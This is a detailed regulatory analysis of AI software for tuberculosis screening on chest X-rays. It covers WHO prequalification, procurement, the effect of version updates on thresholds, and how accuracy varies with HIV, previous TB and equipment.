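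Either sample is large enough to estimate accuracy overall, but not in every group. If 76 of the 760 people with TB also have HIV, a sensitivity of 90% in that group has a margin of error of almost seven percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 97%, which means the tool could miss between three and 17 of every 100 of these patients. A product could therefore pass comfortably overall while its accuracy in people with HIV remained uncertain.

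### The 2026 pilot

WHO's device prequalification programme began in 2011–2012 with devices for male circumcision and covered no other type until 2026, according to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*. That year WHO added condoms, copper intrauterine devices and, as a pilot, TB detection software.

To be eligible for WHO prequalification, the software must replace human readers in screening and triage, and WHO's department for HIV, TB, hepatitis and sexually transmitted infections must already have endorsed it through a policy assessment. So far, the eligible products are those that met the standards in 2025. WHO warns that even an eligible product may not be accepted for assessment. As of early December 2026, WHO does not appear to have prequalified any TB detection software.

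This order helps a relying authority because a company cannot get its product listed, however good its paperwork, until the product has done well on images the company did not choose. The drawback is that a company with a better program may have to wait for WHO's next evaluation before it can apply. In 2025, WHO tried a faster approach for a new class of TB tests that work near the patient, with one team assessing the evidence for the class while another assessed individual products.

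Procurement rules may push makers to apply. WHO's technical overview *Tuberculosis* states that any product recommended by that department must complete prequalification within two years, if a prequalification process exists for it, to remain eligible for WHO procurement. The rule appears alongside information on molecular tests. If it also covers software and the two years run from the start of the pilot, the six products have until 2028.

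Collaborative registration does not yet cover software that reads X-rays, so a national regulator would not automatically get the access it has for medicines. The regulator could see that WHO had listed a product and could read FIND's results, but it would have to ask the company for its list of unresolved bugs.

### Buyers move first

Programmes are going ahead without a listing. On 23 July 2026 the Global Drug Facility and its procurement agent invited companies to apply by 31 December as suppliers of TB detection software, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). Companies that meet the facility's quality and technical requirements will be able to bid in later tenders, and the winners may get a long-term agreement and a place in the catalogue.

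Six days before that call, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Unitaid, a global health agency that WHO hosts, announced agreements with Delft Imaging and DeepTek to lower the price of their software. Public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries can now pay US$2,500 to US$2,850 a year for each X-ray unit, compared with US$7,000 to US$12,000 before. The fee covers unlimited scans, training and software updates.

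In a country that does not register devices, a buyer's quality rules may be the only check on the software. The Global Fund, which finances many TB programmes, keeps its own *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025). It describes one portable X-ray system as compatible with any program that accepts DICOM images, the standard format for medical scans. Compatibility means that the software can open the files, but it does not show how accurately the software reads images from that machine.

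The same organisations also take part at several points. The Stop TB Partnership was among the bodies whose evaluations informed the 2021 guideline, and its Global Drug Facility supplies the software. FIND contributed to the 2021 evidence and ran the later evaluation. None of this suggests that the results are wrong. They are non-profits, and hiding the brand names from the panel was a sensible safeguard. But they all want more people to be screened, so a regulator with no stake in the programme can usefully ask whether a product is good enough for a particular clinic.

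### What a small regulator can use

A regulator asked to register one of the six products can learn a lot from WHO's work without any machine-learning expertise. It can compare the version on offer with the one FIND tested, find the product's results for the intended setting, and write WHO's limits into the registration, including an age of 15 or over, digital frontal images, and a confirmatory test before treatment. One trained person could probably do this in a few days. A regulator relying on an American or European approval would have more to check, starting with whether anyone had assessed the software for use without a radiologist.

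If a product is not among the six, the regulator could ask the company why. An answer such as "we launched after the 2024 call" is easy to verify. The regulator would then have to rely on a foreign approval and published studies, or wait.

The software differs from a prequalified medicine mainly in the evidence of benefit. Clinical trials have shown that standard HIV drugs keep people alive, and a generic tablet that delivers the same dose should do the same. An accurate X-ray reading helps patients only if the clinic can test the people the software flags and treat those who are ill. WHO does not include studies of this benefit in prequalification and makes health ministries and programme managers responsible for them.

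Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in South African prisons in which screening with the software found TB cases that symptom screening had missed, and one in Nigeria in which it cost less per case found. They describe the evidence on cure, survival and quality of life as limited. IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026) covers research in which adding a blood test for inflammation did not improve screening with the software. It describes the software alone as potentially effective and affordable where TB is common. Since both approaches used the software, the comparison cannot show how many lives the software itself saves.

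WHO also leaves the choice of threshold to each programme. As *Beyond overall accuracy* points out, neither the 2021 guideline nor the 2025 statement sets a universal one. A regulator can register the product without setting a threshold, but it should not let the company present its default threshold as WHO-approved.

Using the software on children is likely to cause more trouble. WHO does not recommend it for anyone under 15, yet DeepTek advertises that its product can read X-rays of children aged four and above. In the July agreements, both suppliers promised access for children at no extra cost once a regulator approves that use. A clinic with an unlimited licence pays nothing more to run the software on a child's X-ray, so staff may start doing so before any approval. A national regulator could then be the first to decide on a use that WHO has not endorsed, with only a foreign approval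 to rely on.

WHO has assessed the software only for detecting TB. DeepTek's product detects more than 20 abnormalities, and the July agreements set prices for additional uses such as detecting lung cancer, silicosis (a lung disease caused by dust) and an enlarged heart. A regulator that registers the software without naming the function could appear to have accepted all of its functions on the basis of WHO's assessment of one.

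### Repeating the process for other diseases

WHO already uses similar steps for other products. For TB laboratory tests, it recommends a class of technology and then adds individual products to that class as its advisory group assesses them. Makers of male circumcision devices must present clinical studies to an advisory group and obtain a positive recommendation before applying for prequalification. In August 2025, WHO published target profiles that describe what new TB screening tests should achieve, whatever technology they use (WHO, 2025). Setting such targets for another disease would give makers of AI tools a standard to work towards before WHO had any product to assess.

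However, TB was an unusually good disease to start with, because a laboratory can confirm most cases of lung TB from sputum within days, which lets evaluators find out who was ill. For lung cancer, they would need scans and biopsies, or years of follow-up to find the cancers that everyone missed. Silicosis is harder still. Doctors diagnose it largely from the X-ray itself and the patient's history of working with dust, so a test of the software would mostly measure its agreement with other readers.

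TB also has large international buyers, which gives companies a reason to submit their products to an outside test. A company that makes software for a disease without such buyers has little to gain from a WHO evaluation and could lose sales if its product did badly. To get such companies to take part, WHO would probably need donors or a group of governments to commit to buying only evaluated products.

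Even with these advantages, the process has been slow. The evidence for the 2021 recommendation covered products on the European market by January 2020, and nearly seven years later WHO does not seem to have prequalified one. In that time, makers have replaced all three original products.

Countries could shorten the process by collecting test images before WHO makes a recommendation. Thailand's evaluation of CAD4TB was part of a project to build a dataset for testing TB software. Several African countries could jointly build such a dataset for another disease, with an agreed reference diagnosis for each image and a rule that no company may see the images. The dataset would need to include images of patients with HIV and images from the portable machines their clinics use.

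## Software updates and whether the product is still the same

Delft Imaging updates its TB detection software, CAD4TB, every year, according to *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023). WHO's published assessments of such software are four years apart. A small regulator that relies on an assessment therefore has to check whether a clinic's software is still the version WHO tested. The brand name is little help, because makers usually keep it when they replace the algorithm.

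### What identifies an AI product

A regulator needs to record at least four things to know which AI product it is registering:

- Model version: the exact version number and release date of the algorithm.
- Threshold: the score that the programme has chosen, recorded together with the version it was chosen for.
- Input equipment: the X-ray machines, detectors and image formats that the software accepts.
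- Intended use: the maker's statement, in the wording that applies to that version.

WHO's draft specification for TB detection software covers the version, the image requirements and the intended use, but not the threshold, which each programme chooses. It also covers how each form of the product reaches the user, such as on an offline laptop, on a local server or through the cloud.

Equipment belongs on the list because a new version can change how much the X-ray machine matters. Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, ran versions 6 and 7 on X-rays of 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, taken with five X-ray systems. With version 6, the threshold that detected 90% of TB cases was between 51 and 54 on every system. With version 7, it ranged from 7 to 39. Two of the systems, with thresholds of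 7 and 26, were the same make of machine with different detectors from one supplier. Each system photographed different people, and one had only 17 TB cases, so the equipment may not explain the whole spread. Even so, a programme that had safely used one threshold on all its machines could not assume that a single threshold would still work after the update.

### Why medicines are easier

Regulators call a change to a registered medicine, such as a new supplier or factory, a variation. For the medicines it prequalifies, WHO sorts variations by their likely effect, as described in *WHO publishes Variations Guideline for Prequalified APIs and Medicinal Products*. The manufacturer reports the least important changes once a year. It can make a minor change if WHO raises no objection within a set period, and it needs a letter of acceptance before making a major one.

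A manufacturer that changes an approved tablet usually has to show, when filing the variation, that the tablet still works as it did before. Software makers, however, often release updates to change how the product works, so the regulator has to ask what changed and whether clinics need to do anything about it.

Laboratory tests for TB cause less confusion than software. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* that makers of these tests seldom release new versions and usually rename them when they do, as Cepheid did when it replaced Xpert MTB/RIF with Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra. A purchasing officer can see that these are two products, but could easily take Lunit's versions 3.1 and 3.9 for one product with a minor revision.

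### What one update did

Codlin and colleagues tested those two versions on the same X-rays. The images came from 2,708 people who attended mobile screening in Ho Chi Minh City between 2019 and 2021, and 280 of them had TB according to the Ultra test. Lunit scored the images without knowing the test results. The median score was 0.35 with the older version and 0.61 with the newer one.

With the older version, a threshold of 0.217 detected about 90% of people with TB, at a specificity of 45.8%. At the same threshold, the newer version had a specificity of 23.1%. Out of 1,000 people without TB, the older version would flag 542 and the newer version 769.

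| Lunit version and threshold | Flagged per 1,000 people without TB | Missed per 1,000 people with TB |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 at 0.217 | 542 | 96 |
| 3.9 at 0.217 (old threshold kept) | 769 | 36 |
| 3.9 at 0.480 (threshold reset) | 568 | 96 |

A laboratory that can run 50 tests a day would need four or five more days to deal with the extra 227 false alarms, but the programme would miss fewer patients. In the study, keeping the old threshold meant 570 more tests and found 17 more people with TB, or about 34 tests for each extra patient. The older version needed about six tests per patient found. A well-funded programme might accept the extra testing, but here it would have happened without anyone deciding on it.

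Resetting the threshold to 0.480 returned the results almost to their previous level. The newer version was better overall, with an area under the curve of 0.78 compared with 0.76, and clearly better among men aged 55 and over with previous TB. However, most of the gains were at thresholds that miss more patients than a screening programme would tolerate. At 90% sensitivity, the two versions did not differ significantly.

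Using the maker's default threshold does not solve the problem either. At that threshold, 0.50, the older version missed 26% of the people with TB and the newer one missed 10%. Two clinics that both followed the manual could therefore get quite different results depending on when they installed the software.

The false-alarm figures are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary screening campaign. Most people in the study had taken a laboratory test because a radiologist had already judged their X-ray abnormal, so few of the images showed clearly healthy lungs. This selection doesn't explain the shift in scores between versions, since both read the same images.

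### Earlier comparisons of CAD4TB and qXR

*Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) was the first large comparison of software versions, and it covered two of the products that WHO reviewed for its 2021 recommendation. It used 12,890 X-rays of people with TB symptoms in Dhaka. At 90% sensitivity, the specificity of CAD4TB rose from 61.4% in version 6 to 72.8% in version 7, and the threshold needed fell from 62 to 50. The specificity of qXR rose from 66.8% in version 2 to 74.2% in version 3, and its threshold went from 61 to 60. To stay at about 90% sensitivity, a clinic would have had to change its threshold after the CAD4TB update but not after the qXR update.

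Fehr and colleagues then compared three versions of CAD4TB on X-rays from 9,912 residents of a rural district in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, 99 of whom had laboratory-confirmed TB. Overall accuracy was similar for all three versions, with areas under the curve from 0.78 to 0.80, but their scores differed. The table shows what would have happened if the district had kept a threshold of 40 throughout.

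| CAD4TB version | Median score | Residents sent for a sputum test | TB cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 27.0% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 35 | 45.9% | 11.1% |
| 7 | 11 | 10.3% | 33.3% |

The first update would have sent far more people for testing, and the second would have tripled the share of patients missed. The second error is worse because it is harder to notice. A laboratory notices when its workload nearly doubles, but it may take a drop in tests as a sign that fewer people are ill.

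These studies' results also differ on whether version 7 is better than version 6. It was clearly better in Dhaka, and Nzimande and colleagues found that specificity at 90% sensitivity rose by ten percentage points. In KwaZulu-Natal it was no more accurate. Differences between patients may explain this, and the 99 cases in KwaZulu-Natal are too few to rule out a modest improvement. A regulator therefore cannot assume that an update shown to be better abroad will also be better at home.

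### Tying approval to a version

The simplest remedy is to name the version in the registration and require the company to apply before it supplies a different one. This adds only one line to the certificate, but the resulting applications could overwhelm a small agency. If six companies each updated their TB software once a year, an agency with two device staff would receive an application about every two months for TB software alone.

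The agency could limit its reviews to updates that affect how the software reads an image. Codlin and colleagues suggest that programmes could quickly adopt changes to speed or the user interface, which are unlikely to affect accuracy. But the maker decides which kind of change it has made. According to Codlin and colleagues, changes that affected accuracy have so far been found only when users investigated.

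A regulator could easily check whether an update changed the algorithm by asking for the scores that the old and new versions gave to the same few hundred images. If the scores are identical, the update almost certainly did not change the algorithm, and a clerk can file it. If they differ, the regulator needs to know which threshold gives the new version the same sensitivity as the old version.

Fehr and colleagues want regulators to make companies tell users what has changed and how to adapt. Developers have treated such details as trade secrets, but a clinic does not need the secrets. For Lunit's update, the most useful notice would have been one sentence giving the threshold in version 3.9 (about 0.480) that corresponds to 0.217 in version 3.1, with a warning that the match was estimated in Vietnamese patients.

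### Plans approved in advance

The FDA lets makers agree some updates before they happen. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a maker can submit a plan together with its application for a device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, limited to a small number of specific ones.
2. A protocol for making and testing the changes, with the results that a new version must achieve before release.
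3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. An update that departs from the plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can seize products that break the rules. The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August. According to Healthcare Dive, the agency has authorised such plans under all three of its main routes, and changes must stay within the device's intended use.

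A US clearance with a plan attached is harder for a relying authority to interpret than an ordinary one. The FDA examined the original version and the rules for changing it, but it does not intend to review updates that follow the plan, so only the company may have tested the version on sale two years later. The US clearance would still be valid, but clinics in a country that had registered the original version would be using a different product.

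The regulator should therefore ask for the plan and first check the performance it requires of a new version. If a plan allowed any update that did not reduce the area under the curve, Lunit's newer version would have passed, because its area rose from 0.76 to 0.78. Clinics that kept their threshold would still have had 42% more false alarms. A better rule would set a minimum sensitivity and specificity at the threshold clinics use, and require the maker to publish a new threshold when the scores shift.

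A trained assessor needs perhaps a few days to read an update plan, but doing so could replace the review of several later applications. The FDA recommends that manufacturers outline the planned changes and testing in the device's public summary, and tell users in the labelling that updates may alter performance. A small agency can at least use these documents to find out whether a plan exists, and then decide whether to accept updates made under it or keep registering each version.

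### Reporting changes to WHO

Prequalification could spare national regulators most of this work if WHO checked every update. WHO (2025) already does this for laboratory tests on its list. The manufacturer judges how much a planned change could affect quality, safety or performance, and WHO checks that judgement. WHO accepts low-impact changes without a full technical review. For other changes, it reviews the data, and the changed product must not go on sale until WHO accepts the change. Several small changes can together require a new application.

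In answers to manufacturers' questions, WHO (2025) lists changes to interpretation algorithms, software and cut-offs among those they may need to report. A product changed without prior approval no longer counts as prequalified.

WHO can shorten its own review of a change if a recognised regulator or an EU notified body has already approved exactly the same change. This makes sense for a new plastic pouch, but less so for an algorithm, because a notified body may have assessed the new version of an X-ray tool only for use alongside a radiologist.

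WHO wrote these rules for tests on samples such as blood and sputum, and does not appear to have published equivalent ones for TB detection software. The draft specification allows makers to submit studies of an older version. Lunit's update shows that makers who do so should have to explain any effect on the threshold, because a truthful statement that overall accuracy had improved would not have warned anyone about it. It is also unclear whether a product that WHO endorsed in 2025 stays eligible for prequalification once its maker releases a new version.

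### Running two versions side by side

*Beyond overall accuracy* recommends treating an update as a change to a clinical intervention, testing the new version in the background before it affects patients, and having a plan for going back to the old one. The reviewers synthesized this procedure themselves and nobody has tested it as a whole, but each step is practical.

A screening programme could keep acting on the old version's scores while the new version reads the same images. If the programme normally flags 20% of people, 500 X-rays would be enough to estimate that share to within about 3.5 percentage points and notice a jump to 30%. They would be far too few to measure sensitivity, because at 1% prevalence only about five of the 500 people would have TB.

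The programme could then choose the new threshold that flags the same share of people as before. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes a TB programme in Manila that used referral rates in a similar way. At its initial threshold of 25, the programme referred 37.5% of people for testing, above its limit of 35%, so it raised the threshold to 28 after checking 88 results. Matching the earlier referral rate keeps the workload steady, but it doesn't show how many patients the software now misses.

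A regulator can require two versions to run in parallel with little more than a condition in the registration. The company has more to do, because it must license both versions for a while and keep the old one available. Codlin and colleagues think programmes are unlikely to run both, so a regulator or a large buyer would probably have to insist on it.

### When the update arrives overnight

All these remedies assume that someone in the country can refuse an update. If the software runs on a laptop without an internet connection, the old version stays until a technician replaces it. If the clinic sends its images to a company's server, the company can install a new version overnight, and the next day the nurse can see scores on a new scale under the same product name. No shipment crosses the border, so customs officers and importers have nothing to check.

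According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a change plan has to state whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether they apply everywhere or differ by site. If a company adapts its software to each hospital, two hospitals in one city may be using different algorithms, and neither may match the one the reference authority assessed.

A regulator can still set conditions before it registers a cloud product:

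- The software prints its version number on every result.
- The company gives notice, for example 60 days, before it changes the algorithm.
- Clinics can stay on the old version during that time, and return to it if the new one performs badly.

A country can enforce these conditions only if the company has something to lose there. Buyers may have more influence than a small agency does. The July price agreements with Delft Imaging and DeepTek already cover software updates, so contracts under them could also specify how updates are delivered. A health ministry without a device law can still write the three conditions into a purchase order. If the company changes the software without telling anyone, only continuous monitoring of the software's output will detect the change.

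### The cost of standing still

Keeping an old version also harms patients if the new one is better. In the Dhaka comparison, a clinic that stayed on version 6 of CAD4TB would have sent 386 of every 1,000 people without TB for an unnecessary test, compared with 272 for a clinic that upgraded and reset its threshold. For qXR the figures were 332 and 258. Only the newer versions met WHO's target for a test of this kind, which is 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity.

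Small countries are the most likely to be left with outdated software. A company may update its product in Europe within weeks and never file the paperwork in a country with 40 licences. Clinics there would then keep the weaker version, perhaps without the latest security fixes, because their regulator had strictly followed the rules on sameness.

As a compromise, the regulator could lock the version for a limited period. It could allow security fixes immediately, provided the scores on a fixed set of images did not change, but hold back a new algorithm until the company supplied a threshold for it. After, say, two years, it could require the company to file the update or justify keeping the old version. An agency that cannot judge the company's evidence would still be better off with an older version and a known threshold than with automatic updates.

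Much of the work needs to be done only once for each update. Qin and colleagues call for an independent centre that would test new versions as soon as makers release them. It could work much like FIND's platform, and also publish the threshold at which the new version matches the old one's sensitivity. Regulators could rely on those results much as they rely on WHO's reports on medicines, if the test images came from patients and machines like those in their own countries.

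## Whether accuracy carries over to local patients

Results from a shared set of test images help a small regulator only if the software reads X-rays from local clinics about as well. There is probably more evidence on whether this happens for TB detection software than for any other clinical AI, because several research groups have run the same products on patients in different countries.

Software can do worse in a new place in two ways. Sometimes everyone's scores move up or down, but people with TB still score higher than people without it, and a programme can correct for this by setting a new threshold. In other cases, the scores of people with and without TB overlap more than they did in the original test, and no threshold can restore the original accuracy.

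In *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening*, Wei, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that the algorithm separated people with and without TB very well, with an area under the curve of 0.960. But the threshold that worked best was 0.085, compared with 0.350 in earlier testing. A clinic that kept the 0.350 threshold would have missed every TB patient who scored between the two.

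### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients, images or conditions a tool was tested on and those it is used on. Not every shift affects accuracy. A shift changes sensitivity if it changes the scores the tool gives to people with the disease, and specificity if it changes the scores it gives to everyone else.

| What differs | Example | Effect on accuracy |
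|---|---|---|
| Patients | More people with HIV, or with lungs scarred by earlier TB | Can change sensitivity and specificity |
| Disease stage | A door-to-door campaign finds early TB, while a clinic sees advanced disease | Mainly changes sensitivity |
| Prevalence | 1% of the people screened have TB instead of 10% | Changes neither by itself, but changes the predictive values |
| Equipment | Another detector, a portable machine or scanned film | Can change either |
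| Clinical practice | Who gets an X-ray, and how thoroughly staff then test for TB | Can change either, and can also distort how researchers measure them |

Low prevalence alone can make most flags false alarms, as in the earlier example of a door-to-door campaign. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* reports that only 8.3% of the people a program flagged for TB had it, and attributes this to how rare TB was among the patients. But prevalence seldom changes alone. Where TB is common, more people have had it before, and past TB does affect specificity.

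Places with different patients often have different equipment too. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* reports that the X-ray equipment affected the performance of some products but not others. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* reports that developers trained many of these programs, including qXR, mainly on digital files, which makes film X-rays a further complication.

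*Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* (Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it can be to separate these effects. The study covered adults with a long cough in five countries. In Uganda, staff scanned X-rays from film for 244 of the 267 participants, while all images from the other four countries were digital. If software did worse in Uganda, the reason could be film, but it could also be HIV, which 30% of the Ugandan participants had.

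Software can look less specific in a country that tests less thoroughly, because researchers may count patients whose disease the tests missed as false alarms. The study in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone with drug-resistant TB. Twenty-three of them had TB at the start, but the routine test, a single sputum sample, found only seven. Among people with a high software score and a negative routine test, more than 30% received a TB diagnosis after further sampling or during follow-up. Some of them may have fallen ill later, since follow-up lasted a median of 4.6 years, but a study that stopped at the routine sample would still have recorded some real patients as false alarms.

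### The same score in different places

In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) ran the widest test of products in a country where both TB and HIV are common. They tested 12 products on X-rays from South Africa's national TB survey of 2017 to 2019, using a sample of 258 people with laboratory-confirmed TB and 516 without.

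Some makers recommend 0.5, the middle of the scale, as the threshold. At that threshold, Nexus CXR detected 89.1% of the people with TB, qXR 80.6% and Lunit 80.2%, while ChestEye and XrayAME detected fewer than half. A programme that uses two brands therefore needs a separate threshold for each.

The same version of a product can need different thresholds in different places. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* cites a study in rural north-eastern Nigeria in which version 3 of qXR detected 89.4% of TB cases at its default threshold of 0.50, with a specificity of 62.8%. In the South African sample, version 3 had almost the same accuracy (90.3% sensitivity and 62.3% specificity), but only at a threshold of 0.18. A South African programme that used the Nigerian threshold would have missed about 19 of every 100 people with TB, and lowering the threshold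 to 0.18 would have reduced that to about ten.

CAD4TB's results in South Africa show a problem that a new threshold cannot fix. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) combined data from five South African studies that looked for TB in the community. The table compares its results for CAD4TB version 7 with those from three other groups of patients.

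| People screened | Score that detected about 90% of TB cases | Specificity at that score |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB symptoms in Dhaka | 50 | 72.8% |
| Adults with a long cough in five countries (Crowder and colleagues) | 28.6 | 70.3% |
| South African communities (Scott and colleagues) | 5 | 44.9% |
| South African national survey (Qin and colleagues) | 3 | 55.7% |

The required score was much lower in the two South African groups, and so was the specificity. Disease stage probably explains much of the difference. Everyone in Dhaka and in the five-country cohort had symptoms, whereas 57% of the people with TB in each South African study had none. Early disease leaves fainter marks on an X-ray, so a programme that wants to detect 90% of cases has to set its threshold within the range of scores that healthy people get. In the national survey sample, the median score of people without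 TB was 2, only one point below the threshold.

Most participants in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions* were 55 or older, and fewer than 1% had HIV. Three products detected more than 95% of cases in that test at particular thresholds. When Qin and colleagues applied the same thresholds to the South African images, sensitivity fell to 83% for qXR, 76% for InferRead and 66% for CAD4TB.

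### One test in seven countries

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on X-rays of 3,901 adults who had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks. The clinics were in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. With each product's threshold set to detect 90% of TB cases, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit's INSIGHT CXR met WHO's target of at least 70% specificity at that sensitivity.

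These are averages across seven countries, and accuracy differed between them. An earlier analysis of five of the products by the same team gives results by country for CAD4TB. At a single threshold, CAD4TB detected 93% of cases in South Africa but only 80% in Tanzania. Lowering the threshold to detect 90% of the Tanzanian cases cut specificity there to 48%. Three-quarters of the Tanzanian patients had few TB bacteria in their sputum, so their disease was probably harder to see. In Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar, setting a separate threshold for each country raised specificity to between 77% and 81%.

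Product rankings did not carry over well either. CAD4TB had the highest specificity in the seven-country study but came seventh of 12 in the South African survey sample. Lunit and qXR did well in both, which makes them safer choices for a country without its own results.

### Community screening in South Africa

Scott and colleagues ran version 7 of CAD4TB on X-rays of 501 people with TB and 938 without. At the maker's threshold of 50, the software detected only 62.1% of the people with TB and had a specificity of 89.7%. The table shows the results these rates would produce in a campaign that screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have TB.

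| Threshold | TB patients missed (of 100) | False alarms | Working days at 50 laboratory tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the maker's) | 38 | 1,020 | 22 |
| 5 (for 90% sensitivity) | 10 | 5,455 | 111 |

At a threshold of 5, the campaign would test more than half of the people it screened. The software missed WHO's target by a wide margin, but it may still be worth using. Scott and colleagues estimated that a campaign giving everyone an Ultra test, without X-ray software, would cost US$4,698 for each person found and started on treatment. Using the software at a threshold of 5 would lower that to US$3,745. The campaign would find 59 of the 100 people with TB instead of 65, since the Ultra test itself misses many early cases. The software also flagged all 44 people the researchers judged probably infectious, although some of them had lung cavities, which are easy to see on an X-ray.

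Both South African studies selected participants in a way that affects the figures. The national survey tested sputum only from people who had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so Qin and colleagues had to leave out everyone else. They think this inflated both sensitivity and specificity, but it seems more likely to have lowered specificity, because healthy people with clear lungs are the easiest for software to classify correctly. Scott and colleagues cite a 2024 study that reached the same conclusion. An ordinary campaign would therefore probably have fewer false alarms than the table suggests, but it might also miss more patients.

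### People who have had TB before

TB often leaves scars in the lungs, and the software can mistake them for active disease. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* used PET–CT, a scan that shows both lung structure and where tissue is active, to identify people with old, inactive TB. CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit all scored these people higher than people with normal lungs.

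In the South African survey sample, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 had a specificity of 87.3% among people who had never had TB and 37.3% among people who had. Per 1,000 people without active TB, that is 127 false alarms if none of them has had TB before and 627 if all of them have. For any mixture of the two, where s is the share with previous TB:

false alarms per 1,000 = 127 × (1 − s) + 627 × s = 127 + 500 × s

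| Share with previous TB | False alarms among people with previous TB | False alarms among the rest | Total per 1,000 | Overall specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 121 | 152 | 84.8% |
| 30% | 188 | 89 | 277 | 72.3% |

The software, threshold and X-ray machine are the same in both rows. Only the patients' medical histories differ, yet false alarms rise by more than 80%. In a campaign that screens 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, this means about 1,240 extra laboratory tests, which would take a laboratory that runs 50 a day about 25 days.

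Real countries do differ this much. In Crowder and colleagues' cohort, 12% of the Ugandan participants and 38% of the South Africans had had TB before. With qXR's figures, that would mean 187 false alarms per 1,000 in Uganda and 317 in South Africa. A regulator could make this calculation for its own country using only the published specificities for people with and without previous TB and an estimate of how many people have had it.

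The result is approximate because the specificities come from a case-control sample, in which researchers selected people with and without TB separately and left out those with no symptoms and a clear X-ray. The specificity for people with previous TB is based on only 106 people, a few of them still on treatment, and could plausibly be between 28.5% and 47.7%. If 30% of those screened had previous TB, that uncertainty alone would put the total between about 246 and 303.

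The gap is well established. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, tested InferRead, which has been in the Global Drug Facility's catalogue. At a threshold that detected about 90% of cases, its specificity was 45.9% among people without previous TB and 18.9% among people with previous TB. *Beyond overall accuracy* cites a study of two other products in which specificity fell from about 60% to between 22% and 24%.

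Using separate thresholds for people with and without previous TB does not solve the problem. For qXR to detect 90% of cases in the South African sample, Qin and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.14 for people without previous TB and 0.34 for people with it. Specificity was still only 33.0% in people with previous TB, compared with 66.2% in those without, because scars and active disease produce similar scores. Clinics could compare a new X-ray with the patient's old ones, but many do not keep them.

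### Other lung diseases

Lung conditions other than scarring can also resemble TB. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* reports that, among ten people with silicosis, qXR flagged nine, INSIGHT CXR six and DrAid four. INSIGHT CXR also flagged 70% of people with bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. DrAid had far fewer false alarms overall, with a specificity of 98% compared with 71% for qXR, but a program can achieve that simply by flagging few people.

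In *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software*, Biewer, Tzelios and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of qXR, which analyses chest X-rays for signs of TB, on patients admitted to a large hospital in Lima, Peru. Some patients had a cough or a risk factor for TB and others had neither. According to *Beyond overall accuracy*, the software detected about 91% of the TB cases, but its specificity was only 32% to 44%. A hospital that uses the software to decide whom to isolate would therefore isolate many people who do not have TB. WHO's assessment covers screening and triage, so it may not apply to patients who are already in hospital.

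### HIV and early disease

Advanced HIV infection can make TB harder to see on an X-ray, because a weakened immune system causes less of the lung damage typical of TB. Most studies have found that the software does worse in people with HIV, but the size of the difference varies between studies.

| Study | Software | Result in people with HIV | Result in people without HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, Google's study | Google's TB software | 82% sensitivity, 65% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 72% specificity |
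| Zambia (Somwe and colleagues) | InferRead | 88.9% sensitivity, 36.6% specificity | 91.5% sensitivity, 40.2% specificity |
| South African communities (Scott and colleagues) | CAD4TB 7 | Area under the curve 0.76 | Area under the curve 0.85 |

*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) reports the Google study of 1,978 adults at three Zambian sites, and *Beyond overall accuracy* gives the results by HIV status. The Google study is the most useful of the three for a regulator because the researchers fixed the threshold in advance, as a clinic would have to, whereas Somwe and colleagues chose theirs after seeing the results.

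*Beyond overall accuracy* also cites an analysis that pooled patients from several studies. In that analysis, older versions of CAD4TB and qXR were 13.4 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV, while Lunit was no less sensitive.

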